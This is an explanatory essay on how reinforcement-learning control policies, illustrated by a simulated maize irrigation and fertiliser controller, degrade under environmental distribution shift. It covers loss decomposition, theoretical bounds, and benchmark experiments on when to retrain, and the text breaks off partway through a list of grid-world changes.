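# How reinforcement-learning policies lose performance when their environment changes, and when to retrain them

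## Policies, simulators and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Researchers have applied it to board games, walking robots, stratospheric balloons and fertilising crops. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to what it does. Most developers train the policy in a simulator and then deploy it without further training, while the weather, machinery and prices around it keep changing. The policy may then lose performance, and its owner has to decide whether to retrain it.

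In *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) concluded from simulated maize in Iowa that a fixed policy can handle minor climate fluctuations but needs retraining for extreme weather. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the policy optimises, what has changed in the environment, and how much of the resulting loss any policy could have avoided.

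### A controller for a maize field

A reinforcement-learning controller might decide each morning how much nitrogen fertiliser or water to apply to a field. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls such a controller the agent and whatever it cannot change at will the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment, and so are the field's soil probes and irrigation valves. Wear in a valve counts as a change in the environment, even if the farmer bought the valve together with the controller.

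Each day the environment is in some state (the water and nitrogen in the soil, the growth stage of the crop). The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one growing season. Often later rewards count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

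G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Wang and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 days away counts for a little over a third of its full value. They subtract the cost of the nitrogen applied and a penalty for nitrate that leaches out of the soil from each day's reward, and add the value of the crop on the day of harvest. At 1999 prices, a harvest of 9,243 kg per hectare is worth about 655. Subtracting 70 for 180 kg of nitrogen and less than 1 for leaching leaves an undiscounted return of about 584 for the season, roughly the farm's net income per hectare.

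The formal model behind this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a starting state, the rewards and the transition dynamics p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is optimal if it maximises expected return from every state.

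For irrigation the transition dynamics can start from a very simple piece of bookkeeping. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, a study of irrigation control, use the balance

water tomorrow = water today + rain + irrigation − evapotranspiration − drainage,

where evapotranspiration is the water that soil and plants lose to the air. If the root zone holds 100 mm, no rain falls, the controller adds 10 mm, the air takes 6 and 1 drains away, tomorrow's figure is 103 mm. Rain and the dryness of the air come from outside, and the controller has no say in them. Tomorrow's soil water is uncertain largely because tomorrow's weather is. The transition dynamics of a farm thus bundle two things: the physics of the soil, which hardly changes, and the odds of the weather, which can. When the climate shifts, p(s′ | s, a) shifts with it, though every term in the balance means what it meant before.

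### What the controller cannot see

An MDP assumes that the agent knows the current state, but a farm controller has only a few probes and a weather station. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the same difficulty for a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Its model, the partially observable MDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the state. A policy that uses only the latest observation must do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so the agent needs a memory to act well.

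The textbook form of that memory is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with four cells in a row. The third is the goal, which the agent can recognise, and the other three look alike. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the cells that look alike. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and does not see the goal. Its beliefs for the four cells become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the last cell rises to 0.74, so it can estimate its position fairly well from two observations that only ruled out the goal.

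Neural policies usually use a cruder memory, a short window of recent readings. DSSAT, the crop simulator in the Iowa study, exposes 28 internal variables, some of which a farmer could hardly measure, such as the plants' daily nitrogen uptake. Wang and colleagues gave one policy only ten of them, including rainfall, temperature and soil water, but over a five-day window. In this simulator, at least, the four earlier days of readings helped more than the other 18 variables. In the weather of 1999, the policy with the five-day window used 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while a policy with all 28 variables and no memory used 360 kg for practically the same harvest.

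### Why policies come from simulators and then stay fixed

Learning by trial and error takes many trials. Wang and colleagues trained for 6,000 seasons of 180 days each on a desktop computer; a real field with one maize crop a year would have needed 6,000 years. Robots can complete trials faster, but according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which on hardware would mean months of continuous running, with mechanical wear, falls and a person standing by to reset the machine. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022) explains that crop models stand in for field experiments because the experiments are slow, laborious and expensive.

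The simulator is always wrong somewhere. In the 1999 simulation, the policies' maize yields were about 6 per cent below the average of that year's field trials in the same part of Iowa, which is a good match by the standards of crop models. An average error of this size may do little harm. A more serious problem, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out, is that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the places where the model is inaccurate. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes severe drops in performance when policies move from one to the other. A policy can therefore face changed conditions as soon as it is deployed, even if nothing in the world has changed.

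A policy usually stops learning once it is deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this the "train-then-fix" paradigm, where "fix" means to freeze the policy. They trace it from the backgammon program TD-Gammon through the Go program AlphaGo to controllers for balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped vessels used in fusion research. They say that fixing the policy did no visible harm in these cases because the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or the deployment was short. They also argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. There are still good reasons to fix a policy. Every new version has to be tested, and *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on safe policy updates, notes that updates meant to improve performance often make a policy less safe on tasks it had already mastered.

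A fixed policy keeps the same parameters, the numbers inside its network, but its actions can still vary with conditions. For example, the unchanging rule "if the soil is dry, apply 8 mm when the forecast is above 30 °C and 4 mm otherwise" doubles the water on a hot day. Similarly, when the researchers made every day 2 °C warmer, the Iowa policy trained on 1999 weather cut its nitrogen from 180 to 140 kg per hectare without any change to its parameters. Such responses are not necessarily good ones, because training shaped them only over the conditions that the simulator produced, and beyond those the network extrapolates.

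Developers who want more than this have three main options. Robust training exposes one policy to a chosen range of conditions before deployment, so that it performs acceptably in all of them. Adaptation during use lets the policy change its behaviour in response to recent observations while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a network with a memory might infer from two weeks of readings that this field drains fast. The boundary between ordinary reaction and adaptation is partly a matter of taste. Retraining changes the parameters after deployment, starting either from their old values or from scratch.

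### Five places where a change can enter

The claim that "the environment changed" is too vague to test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes it precise by writing out the probability of everything that happens in one step: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r.

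p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor has its own mechanism, and a distribution shift occurs when at least one of these mechanisms changes. The factor p(s) is separate only at the start of an episode, because the transition dynamics produce every later state. The change can happen between training and use, during use, or both. The farm has examples of each.

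| What changes | Between training and use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states, p(s₀) | The simulator starts every season with moist soil; the real field starts dry | Winters turn drier, and later seasons begin with less stored water |
| Observation mechanism, p(o \| s) | The installed probe reads higher than the simulated one | The probe corrodes and its readings drift |
| Policy implementation, p(a \| s, o) | The farm's cheap processor rounds the network's numbers, which alters some decisions | A software update in July changes the rounding |
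| Transition dynamics, p(s′ \| s, a) | Real soil drains faster than simulated soil | A valve clogs and delivers 7 mm when the controller asks for 10 |
| Reward mechanism, p(r \| s, a, s′) | The developers trained the policy on last year's prices | A regulator introduces a charge for leached nitrate |

The clogged valve belongs under transition dynamics because the policy still chooses 10 mm, but that choice now has a different effect. Policy implementation covers only changes in how the system turns fixed parameters into actions, such as different numerical precision, pruning (removing parts of the network) or different hardware. Wibowo and colleagues do not count it as a shift when the parameters change through learning.

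Prices show why one should judge a change by its effect on the decision. If the prices of maize and nitrogen and the leaching penalty all double, every return doubles and the best policy stays the same, because it depends only on relative prices. In the weights Wang and colleagues used for different years, a kilogram of nitrogen cost as much as 6.8 kg of maize in 1965 but only 4.8 kg in 2020, which is a reason to fertilise somewhat more.

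An environment can also move without shifting, as long as the rule governing the movement stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a constant rule. The change from spring to summer is similarly harmless for a controller that has trained on whole seasons. The classification also depends on what the state includes. In a driving benchmark where the weather stays constant for a whole episode, Wibowo and colleagues classify the weather under initial states. One could classify a uniformly dry season the same way, although transition dynamics is the more natural category for a controller that meets the weather day by day.

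A shift can also be invisible at first in the data that the agent receives. In another example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent can begin an episode on either of two sides. At first, 70 per cent of episodes begin on the left, and an accurate camera shows the agent which side it is on. Later, only 30 per cent begin on the left, but the camera now swaps the two sides in its image, so the agent still sees "left" 70 per cent of the time. The agent can detect the change only when it moves and the image moves the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to infer from observed data which mechanism changed. This is the practical problem for a farmer with falling yields, who needs to know whether to call a technician to fix a drifting probe or whether the climate is getting drier.

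Some changes fit none of the five rows. In *AgriManager*, a benchmark for farm controllers, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate changes in weather, crop or prices from changes in the interface, which consists of the variables a farm measures, the actions it allows and the objective it pursues. A network built for fifteen inputs cannot run if four soil readings are missing. The same happens when a farm offers five possible actions instead of seventeen. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by using language models that read a description of the interface before each decision.

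### A dry summer, a drought, a drier climate

Suppose one summer in twenty has always been very dry. Such a summer is an unusual draw from unchanged conditions, and if the simulator used the right odds, the policy will have been trained on many like it. A volcanic haze that dims the sun for one season changes the odds of the weather temporarily. In a lasting change, the old conditions return less often or not at all, as when very dry summers begin to come one year in five.

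During the first bad season, the three can look identical. "Extreme event" is therefore best used as a neutral term for a rare, large departure from usual conditions, whether or not it signals a lasting change. An example with invented figures shows how slowly the evidence accumulates. A farmer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the odds of a very dry summer have risen from one in twenty to one in five should raise that estimate to about 31 per cent after one such summer. After two in a row, it should be 64 per cent, if the years are independent. Retraining on the drought alone after the first summer could well produce a policy suited to conditions that have ended by spring.

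Whether a drought is an unusual draw or a distribution shift depends on what the simulator sampled as well as on the climate. The Iowa policy was trained only on weather from 1999, so every other year departs from its training conditions, including years that any Iowa farmer would call normal. Behdin and colleagues mention that an agent may treat "black swan" events, which are rare and very damaging, as impossible. A policy trained in a simulator that never produces a drought has no data from which to learn that droughts happen.

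### Splitting the loss

Write J(π, e) for the expected return of a policy π under conditions e. Write J∗(e) for the best expected return that any policy could attain under those conditions with the same sensors and the same possible actions. When conditions go from old to new, the total loss of a fixed policy is

J∗(old) − J(fixed, new) = [J∗(old) − J∗(new)] + [J∗(new) − J(fixed, new)]

The equation always holds because the two J∗(new) terms cancel. The difference J∗(old) − J∗(new) is the unavoidable loss, which remains even with the best policy for the new conditions. The difference J∗(new) − J(fixed, new) is the recoverable loss, which a better policy could eliminate. Three invented cases show how much the two losses can differ.

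| Change on the farm | J∗(old) | J∗(new) | J(fixed, new) | Total loss | Unavoidable | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe drought | 600 | 250 | 220 | 380 | 350 | 30 |
| Soil probe reads too high | 600 | 590 | 450 | 150 | 10 | 140 |
| Maize price rises | 600 | 800 | 780 | −180 | −200 | 20 |

The drought costs the farm more than twice as much as the faulty probe, but a new policy would recover very little of that loss, because maize does not grow without rain or irrigation, whatever the fertiliser plan. The probe causes a modest loss, and retraining would recover nearly all of it, because a policy can learn to correct for the new readings. A manager who went by the fall in income would therefore retrain for the drought rather than the faulty probe, where retraining would help more. When the maize price rises, income goes up, so the unavoidable loss is negative. The recoverable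 loss, which can never be negative, is 20, because the fixed policy earns that much less than a policy retrained for the new price would.

J is an average over the weather that the conditions allow, so a single bad season is weak evidence about it. The formula measures the total loss against the best return possible in the old conditions, not against what the farm actually earned. If the policy made 580 in the old conditions where 600 was possible, the farm's recorded earnings will fall by less than the total loss. Part of the recoverable loss may then be an old weakness of the policy that the change didn't cause.

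Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the recoverable loss is called regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), which concerns the automatic design of training environments, defines regret as the expected return of the optimal policy for an environment minus that of the policy being evaluated. Outside small problems, nobody knows the optimal policy, so experimenters train a new policy on the changed conditions and compare the fixed policy with this re-learned one. If the re-learned policy's training stops short of the optimum, the measured recoverable loss is too small and the measured unavoidable loss is too large by the same amount. The fixed policy can even outperform the re-learned one.

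"Recoverable" means recoverable by a policy made for the new conditions, which may not suit the old ones. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes cases of irreducible regret, where one policy faces two environments and cannot be optimal in both. Two fields with identical probe readings but different subsoils would be an example. At the same reading, one field needs water and the other is about to flood, so a controller that cannot tell them apart must perform suboptimally on at least one of them.

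## What theory says about how loss grows with the size of the change

If an irrigation valve delivers 9 mm when the controller asks for 10, a fixed policy will lose a little performance, and if the valve delivers only 5 mm, it will lose more. Mathematics can partly answer how much more. Theorists have worked out the most any policy can lose after a change of a given size, and how the recoverable loss starts to grow if the fixed policy was optimal before the change. Their results fit the pattern claimed for the Iowa maize, where policies tolerate small changes and fail after large ones, in many systems but contradict it in some.

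### The worst case

The standard worst-case result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores. The lemma shows how accurate the model must be for a policy's return in the model to be close to its return in the real environment. It is symmetric in the two environments, so it also applies to an environment before and after a change.

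In their version, the two returns differ by at most ε if every transition probability and every average reward agrees to within a constant times

(ε / (N·T·G))²,

where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter under discounting, and G the largest return possible over T steps. This is an extreme demand. Take a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1, 100 states and a tolerated error of 10, which is a tenth of the largest possible return. T is then about 230. With G at its ceiling of 230, the constants in the proof require each probability to match to within two or three parts in a hundred trillion. Kearns and Singh only needed the requirement to grow no faster than a polynomial, and they did not try to make it mild.

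Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from a more useful form. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε now be the largest change in the expected reward of any step, and δ the largest share of next-state probability that moves from some states to others. For every policy and every starting state, the expected discounted return V then satisfies

|V(old) − V(new)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

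(Lobel and Parr use the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 2δ, so their second term carries a factor of ½.)

The proof compares a single step in the two environments. The return from a state is today's reward plus γ times the expected return from tomorrow's state. Today's rewards differ by at most ε. A share δ of tomorrow's probability now lands somewhere else, and because no state is worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1 − γ), this costs at most γδ/(1 − γ). The rest of the difference is the gap that remains from tomorrow onwards, discounted by γ. If D is the largest gap at any state, then

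D ≤ ε + γδ/(1 − γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma.

At γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100. Leave the rewards alone and let 1 per cent of the probability move. The bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, so the lemma allows a 1 per cent change to destroy practically everything. At 5 per cent the bound is 495, about five times more than there is to lose. The recursion causes the excess, because it charges a fresh δ at every step, even for runs that have already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability is still in the right place, which after t steps is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. This gives a smaller bound,

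1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

| Probability that moves at each step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

No formula that uses only ε, δ and γ can improve on this bound, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 every day and another gives none. In the old environment, the agent stays in the rewarding state. In the new one, it has a 1 per cent chance each day of moving permanently to the state with no reward, and its expected return drops from 100 to about 50. The agent can't prevent this move, so the whole loss is unavoidable. The lemma limits the change in a policy's own return but doesn't show how much of that change a better policy could recover.

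Most shifts do far less harm than the lemma's worst case, because the probability usually moves to states that are nearly as good. Jamieson's *lecture 2b*, from a course on reinforcement learning, gives the exact identity behind the lemma. The change in a policy's return is the discounted sum of the value lost at each state it visits in the new environment because probability has moved. Suppose the moved 1 per cent leads to a state worth 2 less than the usual one, or two days' reward. The loss is then 0.99 × 0.01 × 2 / 0.01, or about 2, compared with the lemma's bound of 99.

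The guarantee is weaker still for the recoverable loss. The policy that was best in the old environment may perform worse in the new one, and the policy that is best in the new environment may perform better there than it did in the old one. Lobel and Parr add these two differences, so the recoverable loss can be as much as twice the bound, or 99.5 out of 100 for a 1 per cent shift.

*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also bounds the recoverable loss, by the sum of the change in the best possible return, the policy's shortfall in the old environment, and the change in the policy's own return. If the fixed policy was optimal before the previous section's invented drought, these are 350, 0 and 380. The bound adds the two falls in return to get 730, but the recoverable loss is the difference between them, which is only 30.

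### Why the recoverable loss often starts small

These bounds hold for every policy, even bad ones. A deployed policy is usually a good one for the conditions its developers had in mind, and near an optimum, small errors reduce the return only slightly. A graph of the return against one setting of the policy, such as the daily amount of water, is nearly flat around the best setting, like the rounded top of a hill.

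When the environment changes by a small amount x, the best policy parameters shift by roughly kx, for some constant k. A policy that isn't retrained is then roughly kx from the new optimum, so it loses about ½c(kx)², where c measures how sharply performance curves around the optimum. Halving the change therefore divides the loss that retraining could recover by four.

The best possible return usually changes in proportion to the size of the shift, x. Suppose it falls by 10x, while the loss that a better policy could recover is x². A shift of 0.1 then causes an unavoidable loss of 1 and a recoverable loss of 0.01, whereas a shift of 10 causes a loss of 100 of each kind. After a small shift in a smooth system, the return can therefore drop visibly even though retraining would recover almost none of the loss.

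In an irrigation problem with a single decision, the crop needs w mm of water, the policy applies a mm, and the reward is −(a − w)². The need was 5 mm during training, so the policy applies 5 mm. If the need rises to 6, 7 or 9 mm, the reward falls by 1, 4 or 16, the square of the change. A policy made for the new conditions would apply exactly what the crop needs and score 0, so the whole loss is recoverable.

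If the crop also wilts when the shortfall exceeds 3 mm, adding 50 to the loss, the losses at 6 and 7 mm remain 1 and 4, but the loss at 9 mm becomes 66. A grower who had tested the policy only at 6 and 7 mm and extrapolated the curve would have expected 16. The grower could not have predicted the jump from those tests, because it comes from how the crop responds to a larger shortfall than either test covered.

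The square law also assumes that the policy was optimal before the change. If training had stopped at 4.5 mm, the policy would lose 0.25 before any change and 2.25 after the need rose from 5 mm to 6 mm. If the need fell to 4.5 mm instead, the policy would lose nothing. When a policy is imperfect, a small shift can therefore increase its loss roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, or reduce it.

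Loss grows differently when a policy chooses between separate actions. Suppose a farm can draw water from a canal (action A), which pays 10 − d, or from a well (action B), which pays 6, where d is the extra cost of canal water. During training d was zero, and the fixed policy always chooses the canal.

| Extra cost d | Fixed policy (A) earns | Best policy earns | Unavoidable loss | Recoverable loss |
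|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Keeping A costs the farm nothing compared with retraining until d exceeds 4, and d − 4 after that. Income falls steadily as d rises to 4, but retraining would produce the same policy again. The threshold is 4 because the canal initially paid 4 more than the well. If the well had paid 9, the threshold would be 1. To tell whether the policy is out of date, one therefore has to know how good the alternative is as well as how much canal water has gone up.

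### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Researchers have proved the square law for linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied a controller that is optimal for a fitted model but runs on the real system. A fixed policy after a shift is the same case, with the old conditions as the model and the new conditions as the real system. If the model's coefficients are off by at most ε, the controller's cost exceeds that of the best controller for the real system by at most Cε², where C depends on the system.

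Their proof follows the hill argument. An error of ε in the model shifts the matrix that describes the future cost of each state by at most a multiple of ε, which in turn shifts the strength of the controller's response by a multiple of ε. The extra cost equals the square of the shift in the response, weighted by how widely the state varies under the controller. As the system approaches instability, the state varies more widely and the extra cost grows without limit. The theorem therefore requires ε to be small enough for the old controller to keep the new system stable, so that disturbances die out instead of growing.

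A one-dimensional case shows both regimes. Let the deviation from a target be multiplied by a at each step, then shifted by the action u and by noise of variance 1. The cost per step is the squared deviation plus u². For a = 1, the optimal rule is to set u to −0.618 times the deviation. Keep that rule and let a rise:

| a | Average cost, best controller | Average cost, fixed controller | Recoverable loss |
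|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.95 | 2.09 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 2.38 | 3.56 | 1.18 |
| 1.6 | 2.90 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| 1.62 | 2.96 | unlimited | unlimited |

Up to a = 1.2, the loss is small and grows roughly with the square of the shift. Beyond a = 1.618, the fixed rule cancels too little of the deviation at each step, so the deviation grows without bound. The best controller performs almost equally well at 1.6 and 1.62. This is the clearest case of the Iowa pattern, and we can calculate its threshold exactly.

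The general theorems are much less precise about this limit. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) states its quadratic bound for parameter errors up to 1/(256·P⁵), where P is the size of the future-cost matrix. When P is about 1.62, the bound covers errors up to 0.00035, but the controller in the table remains stable up to a shift of 0.618. Mania and colleagues note that no single limit works for every system. If an action has only a tiny effect, an equally tiny change can remove it, and then no controller works. They also point out that designing a controller for the worst case over a set of systems gives a guarantee that covers larger errors, but the loss then grows in proportion to ε.

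Crops and robots don't behave linearly, but loss still grows with the square of the change where returns are smooth. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the dynamics are four times differentiable in the action and the unknown parameters, and that the best policy varies smoothly with those parameters. The second condition holds if the best policy is unique and the return curves downward in every direction away from it. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) shows that the leading term of the loss is a weighted square, in which errors in some parameters count more than errors in others. For example, a large change in the soil below the deepest roots may not reduce an irrigation policy's performance at all, while a small change in how fast the root zone drains could reduce it a great deal.

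A policy's return may not vary smoothly, even when the physics is smooth. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) uses chaos theory to explain why tiny updates to a policy sometimes change its performance greatly. The explanation relies on the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which two nearly identical runs drift apart. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the result as guaranteeing smoothness only when λ is below −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this threshold is about 0.01, so the guarantee no longer holds once runs diverge by more than about 1 per cent per step. With the same γ and λ = 0.1, making the change a thousand times smaller may only halve its effect on the return. The result concerns changes to the policy's parameters, but changes in the environment also push runs apart, so they seem likely to cause the same problem.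 A robot that is about to lose its balance may well exceed the threshold, whereas soil water is probably below it, because a wetter field loses more water and two fields that start with a 10 mm difference in soil water tend to converge.

### An optimal controller with almost no tolerance

In 1978 John Doyle proved that an optimal controller can have arbitrarily small stability margins, which means that an arbitrarily small change in the system can make it unstable. His example is again linear with quadratic costs, but the controller receives only a noisy reading of one of the two state variables and has to estimate the other.

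*no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra. The optimal controller consists of an estimator with strength d, which rises with the noise that drives the system, and a feedback rule with strength f, which rises with the weight that the cost puts on deviations. Now multiply the effect of every action by m. The old conditions are m = 1, and m = 1.01 would be a motor that pushes 1 per cent harder than the designer assumed. The system can be stable only if both

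1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

With d = f = 10,000, increasing m by slightly more than one part in a hundred million violates the left condition, and decreasing it by about one part in ten thousand violates the right one. Since d and f have no upper limit, both margins can be arbitrarily small.

The failure comes from combining an estimate with very strong actions. The estimator assumes that m is exactly 1 when it predicts what each action will do. When the actions are very strong, a tiny error in m makes the estimate noticeably wrong, and the controller then reacts strongly to a deviation that does not exist. If the same controller could observe both state variables, it would remain stable for every m from 0.0004 upwards. In the partially observed case, nearly all of the loss is recoverable, because a controller that divided its actions by the new m would perform almost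 as well as the old one did before the change.

Doyle's result is consistent with the square law, which Mania and colleagues also proved for partially observed systems. They explain that their constants measure how much mismatch a given system can tolerate, while Doyle showed that no single margin holds for all systems. In his example, the loss presumably grows quadratically at first, but over a range too narrow to be useful.

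Reinforcement learning can find such controllers. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a simple policy search on a version of Doyle's problem, with 30,000 random starting points and 100 improvement steps from each. To save computing time, they calculated the returns exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. The best policy performed 8.3 per cent worse than the true optimum. It became unstable when the strength of the actions rose by about 1.1 per cent, a rise about fifteen times larger than the 0.07 per cent that destabilised the true optimum. A policy's score in the conditions it was trained for is therefore a poor guide to how well it will tolerate a change.

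When a small change ruins a fragile system's old policy, learning a new one may also take a lot of data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower limit on the performance lost by any linear controller designed from a given amount of recorded data. For several classic fragile systems, including a variant of Doyle's, that limit is high unless the data are plentiful. A memory window of recent readings does not remove this limit. Doyle's example is extreme, with enormous noise and almost no penalty on control effort, and there is no sign that a maize field resembles it. But it shows that small changes are not always safe.

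### Changed answers and unfamiliar questions

Doyle's controller fails because the best action has changed, and the same readings now require slightly weaker pushes. The clogged valve also changes the best action, since 10 mm is no longer the right amount to request.

A policy can also fail when the correct action in each state has not changed. Suppose a crop needs 0.2 mm of water for every degree above 10 °C, at any temperature, and the simulator produced days of up to 35 °C. The network has in effect learned the rule only up to 35 °C. On a day of 42 °C the crop needs 6.4 mm, but the network has to extrapolate and might supply 5 or 12. The hill argument does not apply here, because it relies on the old policy being optimal in every state it will meet, and training improved the policy only in the states that the simulator produced.

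Loss from a change in the best action depends on how far the dynamics or the rewards have moved, while loss from extrapolation depends on how often the policy meets conditions outside its experience. Suppose a policy has little or no experience of days above 35 °C, and summer daily highs are normally distributed with a mean of 27 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. About 2.3 per cent of summer days then exceed 35 °C. A modest warming of 2 °C in the mean raises that share to 6.7 per cent, nearly tripling the number of days on which the policy has to extrapolate.

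An experimenter can tell the causes apart by training a second policy in the old simulator, with the same physics and prices but a much wider range of starting states and weather. If the second policy copes with the new conditions, the first failed because it had to extrapolate. If the second fails in the same way as the first, the best action has probably changed, and only data or a simulator that reflects the new conditions will help. A heatwave may well involve both causes. The network has never seen such temperatures, and if hot days now come in longer runs, storing more water in the soil beforehand also becomes worthwhile.

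### How errors compound

A wrong action can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. For example, a policy might have a 1 per cent chance of erring each day when the field is in a familiar state. Over a 100-day season, it will act wrongly on one day on average if it recovers overnight from each error. If its first error instead takes the field into an unfamiliar state and the policy acts wrongly from then on, the average is 37 days.

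When a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions, how fast its errors can accumulate depends on the kind of action. With a finite set of actions, the accumulated error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or an amount of water. This can happen even in systems that settle down by themselves when left alone, provided the copying policy is a smooth function of the current state with at most simple added noise.

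The proof uses two systems and two experts. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. A learner that imitates the expert closely will therefore destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, every learned policy eventually did worse than both random actions and no action at all. Doing nothing was worse than the learned policies at first, but its errors did not accumulate.

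*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes from this proof that a better learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem, and looks for remedies in the policy's form and in the data. Simchowitz and colleagues found that copying the expert works well, and errors compound only to a limited extent, if the expert's recorded runs are sufficiently spread out.

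These theorems apply only partly to reinforcement learning. A policy that learns by trial and error in a simulator practises recovering from its own mistakes, which a policy trained to copy a fixed set of recordings cannot do. But it practises under the old conditions. If the clogged valve leaves the field drier, day after day, than any field in the simulator, the policy is eventually in much the same position as one trained on recordings. At first the shift only changes which action is best, but later the policy must extrapolate to conditions that were absent from its training. A shift that seems harmless over a week can therefore cause severe losses over a season.

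Theory therefore allows a policy to tolerate small changes and fail after large ones, but doesn't guarantee this pattern. Doyle's controller fails after a minute change. A drought that kills the maize under every policy is a large change, yet a better policy could recover almost none of the loss. Even where a threshold exists, its position depends on details such as the price of the alternative, the point at which a crop wilts or the range of weather in the simulator, so finding it requires experiments on the particular policy.

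## Controlled experiments in benchmark environments

An experimenter can measure how much change a policy tolerates by training it in a simulator, altering one part of the simulator by a known amount, and running the policy again. This isn't possible on a real farm, where a drought may coincide with new prices and an ageing pump, and no one can rerun the same year without the drought.

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, use this advantage in a test procedure. They run a trained agent twice in a deterministic environment with the same random seeds, so the two runs are identical until they change the conditions in one of them halfway through. Any later difference in return is an effect of the change, and they add up these differences over the episodes. They keep the whole time series because an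 average can hide a decline. In their illustration, three agents all average a return of 10, but one holds steady while another starts highest and finishes lowest. When they cannot choose when the change happens, they forecast each agent's returns for the next 100 episodes, and count one agent as significantly better only if the 99 per cent prediction intervals do not overlap.

Comparing a policy's performance in the changed and unchanged environments gives the total loss. Measuring how much of that loss is recoverable also requires a policy retrained in the changed environment, which benchmark studies often omit. Sometimes, though, researchers can infer from the nature of the change how much of the loss a better policy could avoid.

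### Five changes to one grid

Wibowo and colleagues built a simulated grid in which they could change each of their five components separately. The grid has 30 by 30 cells, ten obstacles and one goal, and the agent sees only a small area around itself. They trained three standard algorithms on it: DQN, A2C and PPO. DQN estimates the return of each action and learns from a store of old experience. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly, using only recent experience, and PPO also limits the size of each adjustment.

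Each algorithm trained for 250 episodes, met one change, and then went on learning for another 150. The experiment therefore tests retraining more than it tests fixed policies. The changes were:

- the agent started on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom (initial states);
- its view shifted by one cell along both axes, with the cells that left one edge reappearing at the opposite edge (observation mechanism);
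- the program rounded the network's outputs before choosing an action (policy implementation);
- the obstacles began to move by one cell per step (transition dynamics);
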